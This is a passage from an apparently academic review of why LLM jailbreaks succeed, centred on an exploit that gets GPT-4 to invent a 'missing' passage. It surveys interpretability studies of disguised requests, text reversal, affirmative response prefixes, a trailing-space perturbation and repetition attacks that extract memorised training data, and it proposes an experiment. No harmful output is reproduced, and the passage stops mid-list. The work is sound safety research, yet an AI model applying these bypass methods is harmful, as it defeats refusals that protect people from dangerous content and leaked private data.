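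A disguise hides that word, which could keep the process from starting. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared requests hidden in computer code with other jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated one direction in the model's internal states for harmfulness, measured at the end of the request, and another for refusal, measured just before the response begins. Successful DAN prompts scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Requests hidden in code scored low on both, close to the scores of harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

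This is close to the test that the research on role play suggested for Lemkin's exploit. The model represented the DAN requests as harmful and answered them anyway, whereas it barely represented the hidden requests as harmful. However, the comparison included only successful jailbreaks, and a low score does not prove that the weak signal caused them to succeed. In the same experiment, requests that another model had reworded to seem innocent also scored low on harmfulness, so a weak signal is not unique to hidden requests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks of various types lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested, though by much less in MPT 7B than in Vicuna 13B.

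A disguise is also useless to an attacker if the model cannot decode it. For a disguised request,

P(harmful answer) = P(model decodes it) × P(model does not refuse | model decodes it)

A harder disguise may raise the second factor, but it lowers the first. In an exploratory test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that the harm signal collapsed when the model could not decode the request. That collapse offers no protection, but it doesn't help the attacker either. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded one common cipher because none of the models tested could read it. With another encoding, about a fifth of the responses from two larger Qwen2.5 models passed a fairly low threshold for harmfulness.

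Some disguises work much better. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that disguises requests by reversing text and needs no hallucination. It succeeded 78.97% of the time on average across eight models. That rate is for the whole attack, so it doesn't measure what the disguise adds by itself, but it does show that an attacker can get harmful answers from a disguised request without asking for anything that is missing.

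Lemkin's account gives some reason to doubt that the exploit needs to conceal the whole message. The version that worked on 5 March 2024 left part of the message readable, and Lemkin writes that a user could try leaving all of it readable. If the exploit still worked well that way, concealment could not be the main cause. Lemkin gives no success rates for the different versions, so the remark is only weak evidence.

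### A harmful opening without a disguise

A response prefix alone can be enough to jailbreak a model, at least among small open models. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, used plain harmful requests followed by a short affirmative opening. They placed the same opening either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the assistant's response.

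On Llama-2-7B-Chat, moving the opening out of the user's message raised the attack success rate from 0 to 0.16, 0.26 and 0.58 on three public sets of harmful requests. The rate also rose on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to as much as 0.68, although that model had answered some of the requests before the move.

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the computation at the current one. They used path patching, which runs a model on two prompts, copies the output of a single head from one run into the other, and measures the change in the next-token probabilities. Their score for each head is

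Δ = KL(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

P_clean is the distribution when the opening is in the user's message, P_jailbreak is the distribution when it starts the response, and P_patched is the distribution after the team copies a head's output from the clean run into the jailbreak run. If the copying restores the clean distribution completely, the last term is zero and Δ equals the whole gap between the clean and jailbreak runs. If it changes nothing, Δ is zero.

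The paper describes the copying in the opposite direction, from the jailbreak run into the clean one. With the formula as written, that would give the highest scores to heads that have no effect, so the description probably contains a mistake.

The next step measures behaviour directly, so it does not depend on the formula in the same way. The team set the output of individual high-scoring heads to zero during the jailbreak. They called a head a "safety head" if removing it raised the jailbreak's success rate and a "continuation head" if removing it lowered the rate. On the set where Llama's rate was 58%, removing three safety heads raised it to 75%, removing three continuation heads lowered it to 44%, and removing three random heads left it at 58%. Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects.

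These names describe what happened in this test, and heads with the same name can do different things. When the models had to judge whether requests were harmful, removing Llama's safety heads cut correct detection from 89.0% to 51.5%, and correct detection was 97.1% after removing Qwen's. Llama's safety heads seem to help it recognize harm, while Qwen's seem to matter more for the refusal itself.

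The success rates need some caution. In the March 2026 version, fixed text rules decided whether a response was harmful, and the models generated only 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Such rules can count an unusually worded refusal as a success. One of the paper's sample responses, for instance, calls the request unethical without using a standard refusal phrase. A response this short also cannot show whether the model would have refused in the next sentence or ever produced anything useful. A later version describes GPT-4 as the judge and gives the same baseline rates for Llama, but it keeps the 32-token limit. The experiment is good evidence that the position of the opening changes how a response begins, but weaker evidence about how much harm follows.

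### Is the continuation specific to safety-trained models?

Deng and colleagues describe a conflict between continuing text and refusing. Kwon used small open models and a similar affirmative opening to test how much of the prefix's influence comes from ordinary text prediction. The opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Larger models refused somewhat more often when given the opening, at 24% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

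Because the prefix comes after the request, it cannot change the internal states that the model has already computed for the request. The 1.5B model answered harmful requests even though those states still clearly distinguished them from harmless ones. A classifier that Kwon trained on the states gave these requests an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

Kwon then blocked the early tokens of the continuation from attending to the prefix, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals stayed low, at about 1%. Blocking the prefix in the base model, which had no safety training to restore, cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A large part of the prefix's influence must therefore come from the general tendency to continue a text consistently. Safety training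 still had a small visible effect. When blocking the prefix made the compliant continuation less likely, about 24% of the lost probability went to words that open a refusal in the safety-trained model, compared with 3% in the base model.

Agreement alone did not produce the harmful text. When the prefix agreed to write a poem, the model rarely refused but produced no harmful instructions, whereas it produced them 47% of the time with the ordinary affirmative prefix. This is relevant to Lemkin's exploit because its response opens with harmful material as well as a promise to help.

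The two papers seem to disagree about individual attention heads. Kwon removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and found no change in refusals. But the model refused practically every plain request in that test, so the effect of losing one head may have been too small to show. Deng and colleagues removed heads during a jailbreak, when refusal and compliance were both fairly likely and a small effect could change the result. A head can influence such close cases without being necessary for refusal in general. The two papers also tested different models.

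In both studies the researchers supplied the prefix, whereas in Lemkin's exploit GPT-4 wrote it. This matters less than it may seem, because next-token probabilities depend on the tokens in the assistant's turn, not on who wrote them. More importantly, Deng and Kwon left the harmful request in the prompt readable, while Lemkin disguised most or all of the harmful text.

### A disguised request and an answer already under way

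*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, includes a case study of a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines concealment with continuation and involves no missing passage. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle. Haiku wrote out the hidden word, gave a sentence of general information, and then refused to go further.

The team analysed this response with attribution graphs, which break the model's internal activity into "features" (patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept or kind of text) and estimate how the features affect one another and the next token. For a plain request, the graph shows a short chain. Features for "bomb" and "make" combine into features for making a bomb, which activate features for harmful requests. Those features promote the word "I", which usually opens Haiku's refusals.

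With the puzzle, this chain did not form before the response began. The graph indicates that Haiku had not decoded the request when it wrote its first word, "bomb". Separate computations each promoted some of the letters, and together they made the complete word the most likely output, but the model never combined the letters into a representation of a bomb. About 10% of the time it would have produced a misspelled version. At that stage, the model had no internal representation of a harmful request to refuse.

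Haiku still did not start refusing after it had written the word, even though the word was now in its context in plain language. At that point, two features related to harmful requests were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were for the plain request. The next few words came mainly from copying and grammar. The team suspected that Haiku had represented the subject and the request for instructions separately, without connecting them.

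The team tested this by artificially activating a feature for making a bomb just after Haiku wrote the hidden word. This activated the harmful-request features and could cause an immediate refusal. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the chance of a refusal to only 6%. The difference supports the team's explanation that Haiku had not connected the subject to the request.

Haiku made that connection by restating the request at the start of its answer. Features for making a bomb then reached about 80% of their normal strength. But by then the model had begun an explanatory sentence, and the most likely next words continued it. The chance that it would switch to a direct refusal at this point was about 5%. After one more word, about 30% of the possible continuations still avoided giving specific information. Once the sentence became specific, nearly all the likely continuations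 stayed on the subject until the end of the clause or sentence.

### Why did the refusal wait for a new sentence?

The model began its refusal at the start of the next sentence with the word "However". Features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote that word. The start of a sentence is one of the few places where a response can change direction and remain grammatical.

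The team tested this explanation in two experiments, setting the new-sentence features to zero in both. In one, they also held fixed the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. In the other, they let the attention patterns change in response, and Haiku continued with the harmful answer.

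The new-sentence features therefore affected both the connecting word and which earlier tokens the model drew on. The second effect was important for starting the refusal. Attribution graphs do not show how attention patterns form, so the method could not trace the most important step. In another test on the same model, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the output contained no sentence breaks. This fits the explanation, but the published evidence for the increase is an example rather than a success rate.

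A case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) complicates the idea of concealment, because a simpler disguise for the same word made Haiku more cautious than no disguise at all. With this disguise, Haiku immediately refused the original request. It also refused a harmless question about detecting bombs, which it answered when the word was written plainly or disguised with the original puzzle.

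The refusal also misdescribed the harmless question, as if the user had asked how to create a bomb. According to the graph, the opening words had already committed the sentence to a refusal, so the model filled in something it would normally refuse. When the team suppressed the refusal features, the sentence correctly mentioned detection instead. Consistency within a sentence can thus keep a mistaken refusal going, just as it kept the partly harmful answer going in the original case.

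The team could not explain why Haiku refused the simpler disguise. They speculated that it resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. If they are right, a disguise works only when the model has not already learned in training to refuse prompts that look like it.

One prompt on one model is a narrow basis for a general theory, but Chua and colleagues provide some broader support. They measured harmfulness both before and during the response. At the end of the prompt, the signal for requests hidden in code was close to that for harmless requests. It was clearly higher once the model was writing its answer, though still weaker than for ordinary harmful answers. So late recognition also occurs with a different disguise and other models. But they compared only the token where the signal peaked for each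 kind of prompt, so their results cannot show that sentence boundaries play a role.

### What could the missing source add?

Concealment and continuation may explain how Lemkin's exploit gets started, but they fit less well with what followed. Haiku stopped at its first opportunity to start a new sentence, while GPT-4 wrote many sentences of election disinformation without refusing at the start of any of them, even though the harmful text was in front of it in plain language.

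The missing source could account for this difference. If the response is supposed to be a passage from an existing document, a new sentence is still part of that passage, and a refusal would interrupt it. Haiku was answering a user, and a sentence beginning with "However" is natural in an answer. The missing source would then make refusal less likely after the opening, as well as making the model invent something.

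Other explanations are just as plausible. GPT-4's safety training may have been weaker on partisan text than Haiku's was on explosives. The exploit's opening was also longer than the single word in Haiku's puzzle, so it could have established the style and subject more firmly. And the two models came from different companies, with different training. Lemkin's collection includes weapon instructions, but the paper doesn't analyze whether or where the model hesitated in them.

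A second possibility is that the missing source matters only because the model has nothing to copy and must write new text. A simple request to continue the passage would also require new text, without falsely claiming that the rest exists. If both requests led to harmful text equally often, the jailbreak would not depend on hallucination.

The missing source could even make the exploit less reliable, since the model can reply that the requested part does not exist. It can't use that reply to refuse an open request for a continuation.

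The available evidence is not enough to decide between these possibilities. Lemkin's demonstration with meaningless text involved nothing harmful. Anthropic's study of Haiku includes a made-up academic citation, but that case involves a missing fact rather than a missing passage, and the request was also harmless.

### The experiment that would settle it

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several ingredients, which makes it possible to measure each one separately and to see whether some work only together. With three ingredients, each either present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Most of them have no direct test:

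| Concealment | Missing source | Harmful response prefix | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Plain harmful requests, which most of the models above nearly always refused |
| Yes | No | No | Liu and colleagues, for a complete attack that may do more than disguise the request |
| No | Yes | No | None with harmful requests |
| No | No | Yes | Deng and colleagues and Kwon |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
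| Yes | No | Yes | Transformer Circuits Thread, for one prompt in which Haiku wrote the opening itself |
| No | Yes | Yes | None, apart from Lemkin's remark about readable text |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lemkin, without success rates |

The most informative comparison is between the last row and the sixth. Let p₁ be the success rate with all three ingredients, and p₀ the rate with concealment and a harmful prefix but no missing source. The effect of the missing source can then be expressed as an odds ratio:

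[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the missing source adds nothing. If p₀ were 60% and p₁ were 62%, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the exploit would work mainly by disguising the request. If p₀ were 5% and p₁ were 60%, the ratio would be 28.5, and Lemkin would be right to put hallucination at the centre of the explanation.

The other rows are necessary because the effect of one ingredient may depend on another. For instance, a missing source might help only when the harmful text is disguised, because a model that recognizes the harm refuses before it looks for the passage. The ratio would then be large with the disguise and close to 1 without it.

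If the condition without a missing source asked for a part of the passage that exists, the model could copy it, and any difference in results might come from the lack of new text. A better control would openly ask for a continuation of the same passage. The model would then have to invent text in both conditions, but only one prompt would present that text as already existing.

The response prefix is also hard to vary separately from concealment in an ordinary chat, because a model that decodes a concealed harmful opening tends to write it at the start of its answer. On an open model, researchers could fix the first words of the response and compare a harmful opening with a neutral one of the same length. They could also measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt and at each sentence boundary, which would show whether a missing source changes what the model recognizes or only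 what it writes next.

Such an experiment would need about 350 independent trials for each combination, or some 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need many different harmful requests, since repeating one request hundreds of times would reveal little about the others. The responses would have to be long enough to include several sentence boundaries.

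Lemkin did not run this experiment, and all of the paper's harmful examples belong in or near the last row of the table.

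## Does a hallucinating model return to its state before RLHF?

According to Lemkin, the exploit returns GPT-4 to its state before RLHF, when it was a text completer without a filter. If so, the missing source would switch off safety training along with everything else GPT-4 had learned as an assistant. Another possible reading is that GPT-4 remained an assistant throughout and carried out a request that looked harmless.

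### What would count as reversion?

A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so reversion has to be a claim about output. It means that, in a particular context, the trained model's next-token probabilities lie close to those of its base model. If c is the prompt plus the response so far, p the trained model and p₀ now the base model itself, the distance is

D(c) = KL(p(· | c) ‖ p₀(· | c))

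where the dot stands for every possible next token. Under full reversion, D would be near zero throughout the invented passage. Researchers would also need values of D for ordinary answers, since the two models agree about many tokens anyway, such as the second half of a long word.

A model can rarely refuse without having returned to its state before RLHF. Suppose that in some context the base model would refuse 1% of the time, write the passage the user wants 20% of the time, and write something unrelated 79% of the time. A trained model with probabilities of 1%, 95% and 4% refuses just as rarely, but its KL divergence from the base model is about 1.4 nats because it is still far more likely to do what the user asked.

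Lemkin's claim is therefore stronger than it needs to be. Mismatched generalization, in which only safety training loses its effect, would be enough to explain the missing refusals. Reversion also requires all other training to lose its effect, including the training to follow instructions. Lemkin could not calculate D, because GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet are closed models and their base models are not public.

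### Memorised text from ChatGPT

The strongest related evidence comes from research on privacy. Language models memorise some of their pre-training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to recover such text from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team combined public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte reference set. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in that set. This is a strict test, because they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens between recent news articles and older training data, apart from direct quotations.

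With ordinary prompts, 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but has no chat training. The team found that long repetition could make ChatGPT stop answering as an assistant and produce text like ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but memorised passages appeared about 150 times as often as with ordinary prompts. For $200, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including poems, code and people's contact details.

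This looks like reversion, and the team described ChatGPT as behaving like a base model. However, they judged this from the text it produced, not from its next-token probabilities. ChatGPT also produced memorised text at about three times the rate of the model they used as the base for comparison, apparently gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If ChatGPT had simply returned to its earlier distribution, the two rates should match. The prompts for the two models were different, though, so the gap could have another cause.

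A second experiment shows the effect of chat training more clearly. The team gave ChatGPT and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages recovered from ChatGPT, then checked whether each model produced the last 50 tokens exactly. ChatGPT did so in 3.5% of cases and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 75%. ChatGPT had already produced all these passages under the other kind of prompt, so its training had hidden them without erasing them. The chat format may be part of the reason, because it makes a model answer a piece of text when a base model would continue it.

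The conference version of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that its two attacks "undo a language model's alignment". Recovered passages can show that a safeguard against revealing training data failed, but not that all the other effects of alignment training disappeared.

### Why repetition has this effect

In pre-training, developers join documents into one long sequence, with a marker token between them. A model learns that text before the marker is irrelevant to what follows. Nasr and colleagues suspected that long repetition had a similar effect, making ChatGPT continue as if it were starting a new document. In LLaMA 7B, they found that part of the model's internal state at the repeated tokens became very similar to its state at the start of a text.

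*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Language models usually give unusually high attention to the first token of a text, which seems to help them write fluently. LLaMA-2 identifies this token through attention heads in its first layer, which mostly draw on tokens that differ from the current one. At the first token, they have only that token to draw on, and a long run of identical tokens produces almost the same result. A few neurons then amplify the repeated tokens as if each were the beginning of a text, and later layers give them too much attention.

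The team also proved a result about sequences of k fixed tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of a token x. As n grows, the model's internal state at the last copy approaches its state for x alone. Roughly, the fixed tokens receive a shrinking share of the model's attention as copies are added. If every token received equal attention, their combined share would be k / (k + n), or 2% for 20 fixed tokens and 980 copies.

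In that limit the instruction no longer affects the output, which is very close to Lemkin's claim that hallucinated text is "unconditioned" on the prompt. But Lemkin's prompt still influenced the output and did not rely on long repetition, so there is little reason to expect the same failure.

RLHF is not necessary for this failure either. Yona and colleagues found it in LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Holding the output of one neuron in LLaMA-2 at its normal value prevented the failure in their examples and changed scores on five standard tests by less than one percentage point. ChatGPT may therefore have stopped acting as an assistant because it was no longer tracking the conversation, including the markers that normally lead it to respond as one. This is an inference, because the team did not examine ChatGPT. They also write that it is still unclear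 how memorised text then leaks out.

### What OpenAI changed

In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about their study, Nasr and his coauthors distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way to take advantage of that flaw. A filter that blocks repetitive prompts stops one exploit. The model still has the memorised text and can still diverge from its usual behaviour, so a different prompt might succeed.

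The team told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of security research at Dropbox, reports that OpenAI was filtering such prompts by around the time the team published. Breitenbach and Wood found a variation that the filter missed and used it to recover memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this on 24 January 2024 and found five days later that OpenAI had extended the filter to cover it.

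The observed changes affected which prompts reached the model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also retrained the models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports similar divergence in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in GPT-5-mini. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes experiments in August and September 2025 that extracted copyrighted training text from production models despite their safeguards.

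### A formatting habit that overrides refusal

A much smaller change to the input can also bring back behavior from pre-training. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adding a single space to the end of the chat template, just before the response, made some open models answer harmful requests. On 100 such requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B, and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. It stayed at zero for Llama-2. The team counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, and this method matched their own judgment in 74 of the 80 cases they checked.

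Their explanation begins with how models divide text into tokens. A space before an ordinary word is usually part of that word's token, so a space appears as a separate token only in unusual places. In a sample of web text, the next token after a separate space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they compared. With the added space, Vicuna began 82% of its responses with a number, up from none. A response that starts with a number is usually a list, and refusals rarely begin with a list of steps.

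This explanation does not cover every affected model. Of the seven small models the team considered affected, only Vicuna, Mistral and Guanaco switched to numbers. Adding a space did not make Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 less safe, although adding some other single characters did.

The team also tested a repair by fine-tuning one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 general instructions and another on the same instructions with a space before each response. When tested with the added space, the first copy gave harmful responses 99% of the time and the second 23%. The second copy had seen no more examples of refusal than the first, so the improvement probably came from practice at responding normally after a space. The second copy was still vulnerable to other characters.

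Of the experiments considered here, this one gives the clearest example of something like reversion in a jailbreak, but the effect may last only a token or two. Pre-training seems to determine how the response opens, but the model then writes a numbered answer to the user's question, as an assistant would. Lin and colleagues did not compare the later tokens with a base model's, so their results do not show how long the influence of pre-training lasted.

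### Does fine-tuning erase earlier behaviour?

The memorised passages show that fine-tuning can leave earlier knowledge in place. Further training can also bring earlier behaviour back, often with little data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency "elasticity" and divides it into resistance and rebound.

The test of resistance used three Llama base models, each fine-tuned and saved in three successive versions. Earlier versions were then trained on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text produced a lower loss, meaning less prediction error, in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different text, so part of the gap could simply reflect more predictable writing by the earlier versions.

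To test for rebound, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe behaviour. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster, before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

Ji and colleagues explain this with an analogy to springs connected end to end. When something disturbs the model, its distance from each set of training data changes by an amount that satisfies

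|Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ ≈ constant

where |Dᵢ| is the size of data set i and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the model's KL divergence from that data. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the same disturbance moves the model 1,000 times further from the safety data than from the pre-training data. The derivation relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the team lists as its main theoretical limitation.

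According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this account, the training examples most likely to cause reversion are those that differ most from what the safety-trained model would predict.

These results concern training that changes a model's parameters. A prompt does not change them, so elasticity cannot explain how a model might revert in the middle of a conversation and then refuse the next message. Ji's results make it more plausible that pre-training behaviour remains available after RLHF, but they do not show that a hallucination triggers it.

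### Could the model still be acting as an assistant?

A simpler rival explanation is that GPT-4 tried to comply with what looked like a routine request to process some text. On this view, its training to be helpful was working normally, and only its recognition of harm failed. This would explain why GPT-4 kept following instructions about the form of its output. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly in Anthropic's case study, where it began to answer a disguised request and then refused in the next sentence.

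A model that follows instructions while hallucinating could still have reverted to its state before RLHF, because base models can also pick up a pattern or a requested style from their context, and the exploit's prompt supplied both. The difference should be clearer in details that depend on assistant training. For example, a chat model normally ends its turn when it finishes the passage, whereas a base model may continue into unrelated material, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did after the sentence about the president. Lemkin's examples do not include a base model's response to the same prompt, so they don't allow this comparison.

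### Measuring drift from the assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide another way to test the two readings. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded each model's average internal state while it answered. For each model, they subtracted the average for these characters from the average for its normal behaviour. The result, v, is a direction that points towards the usual assistant. For an internal state h, the dot product h · v measures how far the model is in that direction.

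This position is related to safety. The models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time when prompts gave them a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. In Qwen and Llama, keeping the score from falling below a typical value for the assistant cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability.

Models also drifted from the assistant character without any jailbreak. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing but moved away when users described emotional distress or pressed the models about their own nature. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position relative to that character.

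Lemkin's exploit could push the score in either direction. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant character when given clearly defined tasks or asked to edit text, and recovering part of a passage resembles such a task. They also found that models drifted away from that character when asked to write in a particular author's voice, and the exploit produces text in someone else's voice. The score might therefore start high and fall as the invented passage continues.

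The axis measures distance from the assistant, not closeness to the base model, so a low score would not establish reversion. When the team pushed models far away from the assistant, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style that is not typical of web text. The axis also partly predates assistant training. Moving base models along it towards the assistant made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. A high score during a harmful hallucination would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model was still acting as an assistant.

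Researchers could measure both this score and D on Gemma 2 27B, which has a public base model. If both fell sharply when the model began to invent text, Lemkin's account would gain considerable support. If the score fell but D stayed high, the model would more likely have taken on another character, as it does in role play. If both stayed high, the rival reading would be the better explanation, and the assistant would have failed to recognise the harm.

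## Do hallucination and harmful compliance share a cause?

If GPT-4 was still acting as an assistant when it invented Lemkin's missing text, it had two reasons to decline: the passage did not exist, and the content was objectionable. If models use the same mechanism to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests, one fault could explain why GPT-4 did neither. If the mechanisms are separate, making up text may be no more likely than other tasks to weaken a refusal.

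### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model avoids making up facts. It also contains the jailbreak case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both analyses use attribution graphs.

The team asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku had no information about that name. In a chat, it apologized and said it could find no record of such an athlete. When the team gave it the start of a sentence without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball", as a base model might.

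In the graph for the apology, sports features pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly. Haiku therefore seems to decline by default in a chat, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that default.

Haiku can answer questions because "known answer" features suppress its default of not answering. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates these features, and Haiku answers "basketball". When the team artificially activated them for the same question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for the Jordan question sometimes made Haiku's answer uncertain.

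The "known answer" features can misfire and cause a hallucination without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of these features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough brought back the apology. Haiku apparently recognized the name, which switched off the default even though it could not name one of his papers.

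These features are only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they replaced.

Lemkin's exploit could set off a similar false trigger. The prompt supplies a passage and asks for part of it, so features that signal an available answer might activate even though that part is missing. No published work has traced this in any model. Haiku's default also depends on the chat format. A model that had stopped acting as an assistant might lose the default altogether, and could then invent text without a false trigger.

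### Is refusing harm the same mechanism?

Haiku declines to answer for lack of knowledge by default, unless something suppresses that response, but it refuses harmful requests only when something activates the refusal. For example, it will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

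Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pre-training. These features feed into general features for harmful requests, which respond mostly in chats. The team suspects that pre-training gives the model many separate concepts of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal. On this account, a hallucination requires a false signal that the answer is known, whereas a jailbreak can succeed because the signal of harm is missing.

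Refusals triggered by harmful requests and by a lack of knowledge could still share the same final step. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that chat models rely on one direction in their internal states to refuse harmful requests. Removing it effectively disabled these refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a similar direction when they decline to answer because they don't know.

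They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in a similar form. Each set had an unanswerable question, often about something that does not exist, and a request that was harmful or invaded someone's privacy. The other two prompts were answerable and harmless versions of these. If h is a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, the two directions are

d_ignorance = average of [h(unanswerable) − h(answerable)]

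d_harm = average of [h(harmful) − h(harmless)]

The team compared them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the layer where they agreed most, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. (The paper also splits each direction into a large shared part and a smaller separate part, but the sizes of these parts follow arithmetically from the cosine, so they are not further evidence.)

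The shared part made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "yes" less likely. The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers, where words about what information is available became more likely for ignorance, and words about law and privacy became more likely for harm. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

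A classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained to detect unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting harmful prompts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The signal for ignorance therefore seems to include more that is specific to it than the signal for harmfulness does.

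*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar overlap by another method. Of the 1,000 features most associated with safety refusals, 77% to 80% were also among the top 1,000 for refusing questions with no determinable answer. Safety refusals overlapped about as much with the other kinds of refusal compared, so the shared features may relate to refusal in general.

Both results describe cases in which models did refuse. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined the two problem prompts and answered the other two. Hallucinations and jailbreaks occur when a model fails to decline. The shared step could have failed, or the signal that should have triggered it could have been missing or, as in Haiku's jailbreak, late.

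### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, proposed that hallucination and harmful compliance share a cause, which they call over-compliance. They argue that a model makes up an answer because it tends to give people what they ask for, even when the result is false or unsafe. They looked for this tendency in individual neurons, the small units in a model's feed-forward layers.

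The search started with trivia questions. For each model, the team sampled ten answers per question and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the actual answer. The team then measured how much each neuron contributed at each token:

contribution of neuron j at token t = ‖h_t(j)‖ / ‖h_t‖

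Here h_t is the layer's output at that token, h_t(j) is the part that comes from neuron j, and the double bars denote the length of a vector.

The team used these contributions to train a classifier to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones and from the filler words around both. The training penalized every nonzero weight, so nearly all neurons ended up with a weight of zero. The H-neurons are the few with positive weights, whose activity indicated a wrong answer. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in the six models.

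In Llama-3.3-70B, the H-neurons detected hallucinated trivia answers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for an equally small set of random neurons. On biomedical questions, accuracy was 74.3% for the H-neurons and 66.9% for the random ones. The random neurons did much better than guessing, so information about hallucination is spread widely through the model but is more concentrated in the H-neurons.

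The team also asked the models about things that do not exist, such as the manufacturer of an invented medicine. This test is the closest to Lemkin's request for a missing passage. The classifier's accuracy was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and at least 71.9% for four other models. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 43.1%, worse than both guessing and the 50.6% from random neurons. What the classifier had learned from that model's trivia mistakes did not carry over to its made-up answers about things that do not exist.

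### Does turning the neurons up cause compliance?

To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models generated answers. They measured how often a model:

- answered a question with a false premise instead of correcting it,
- followed misleading information in the prompt,
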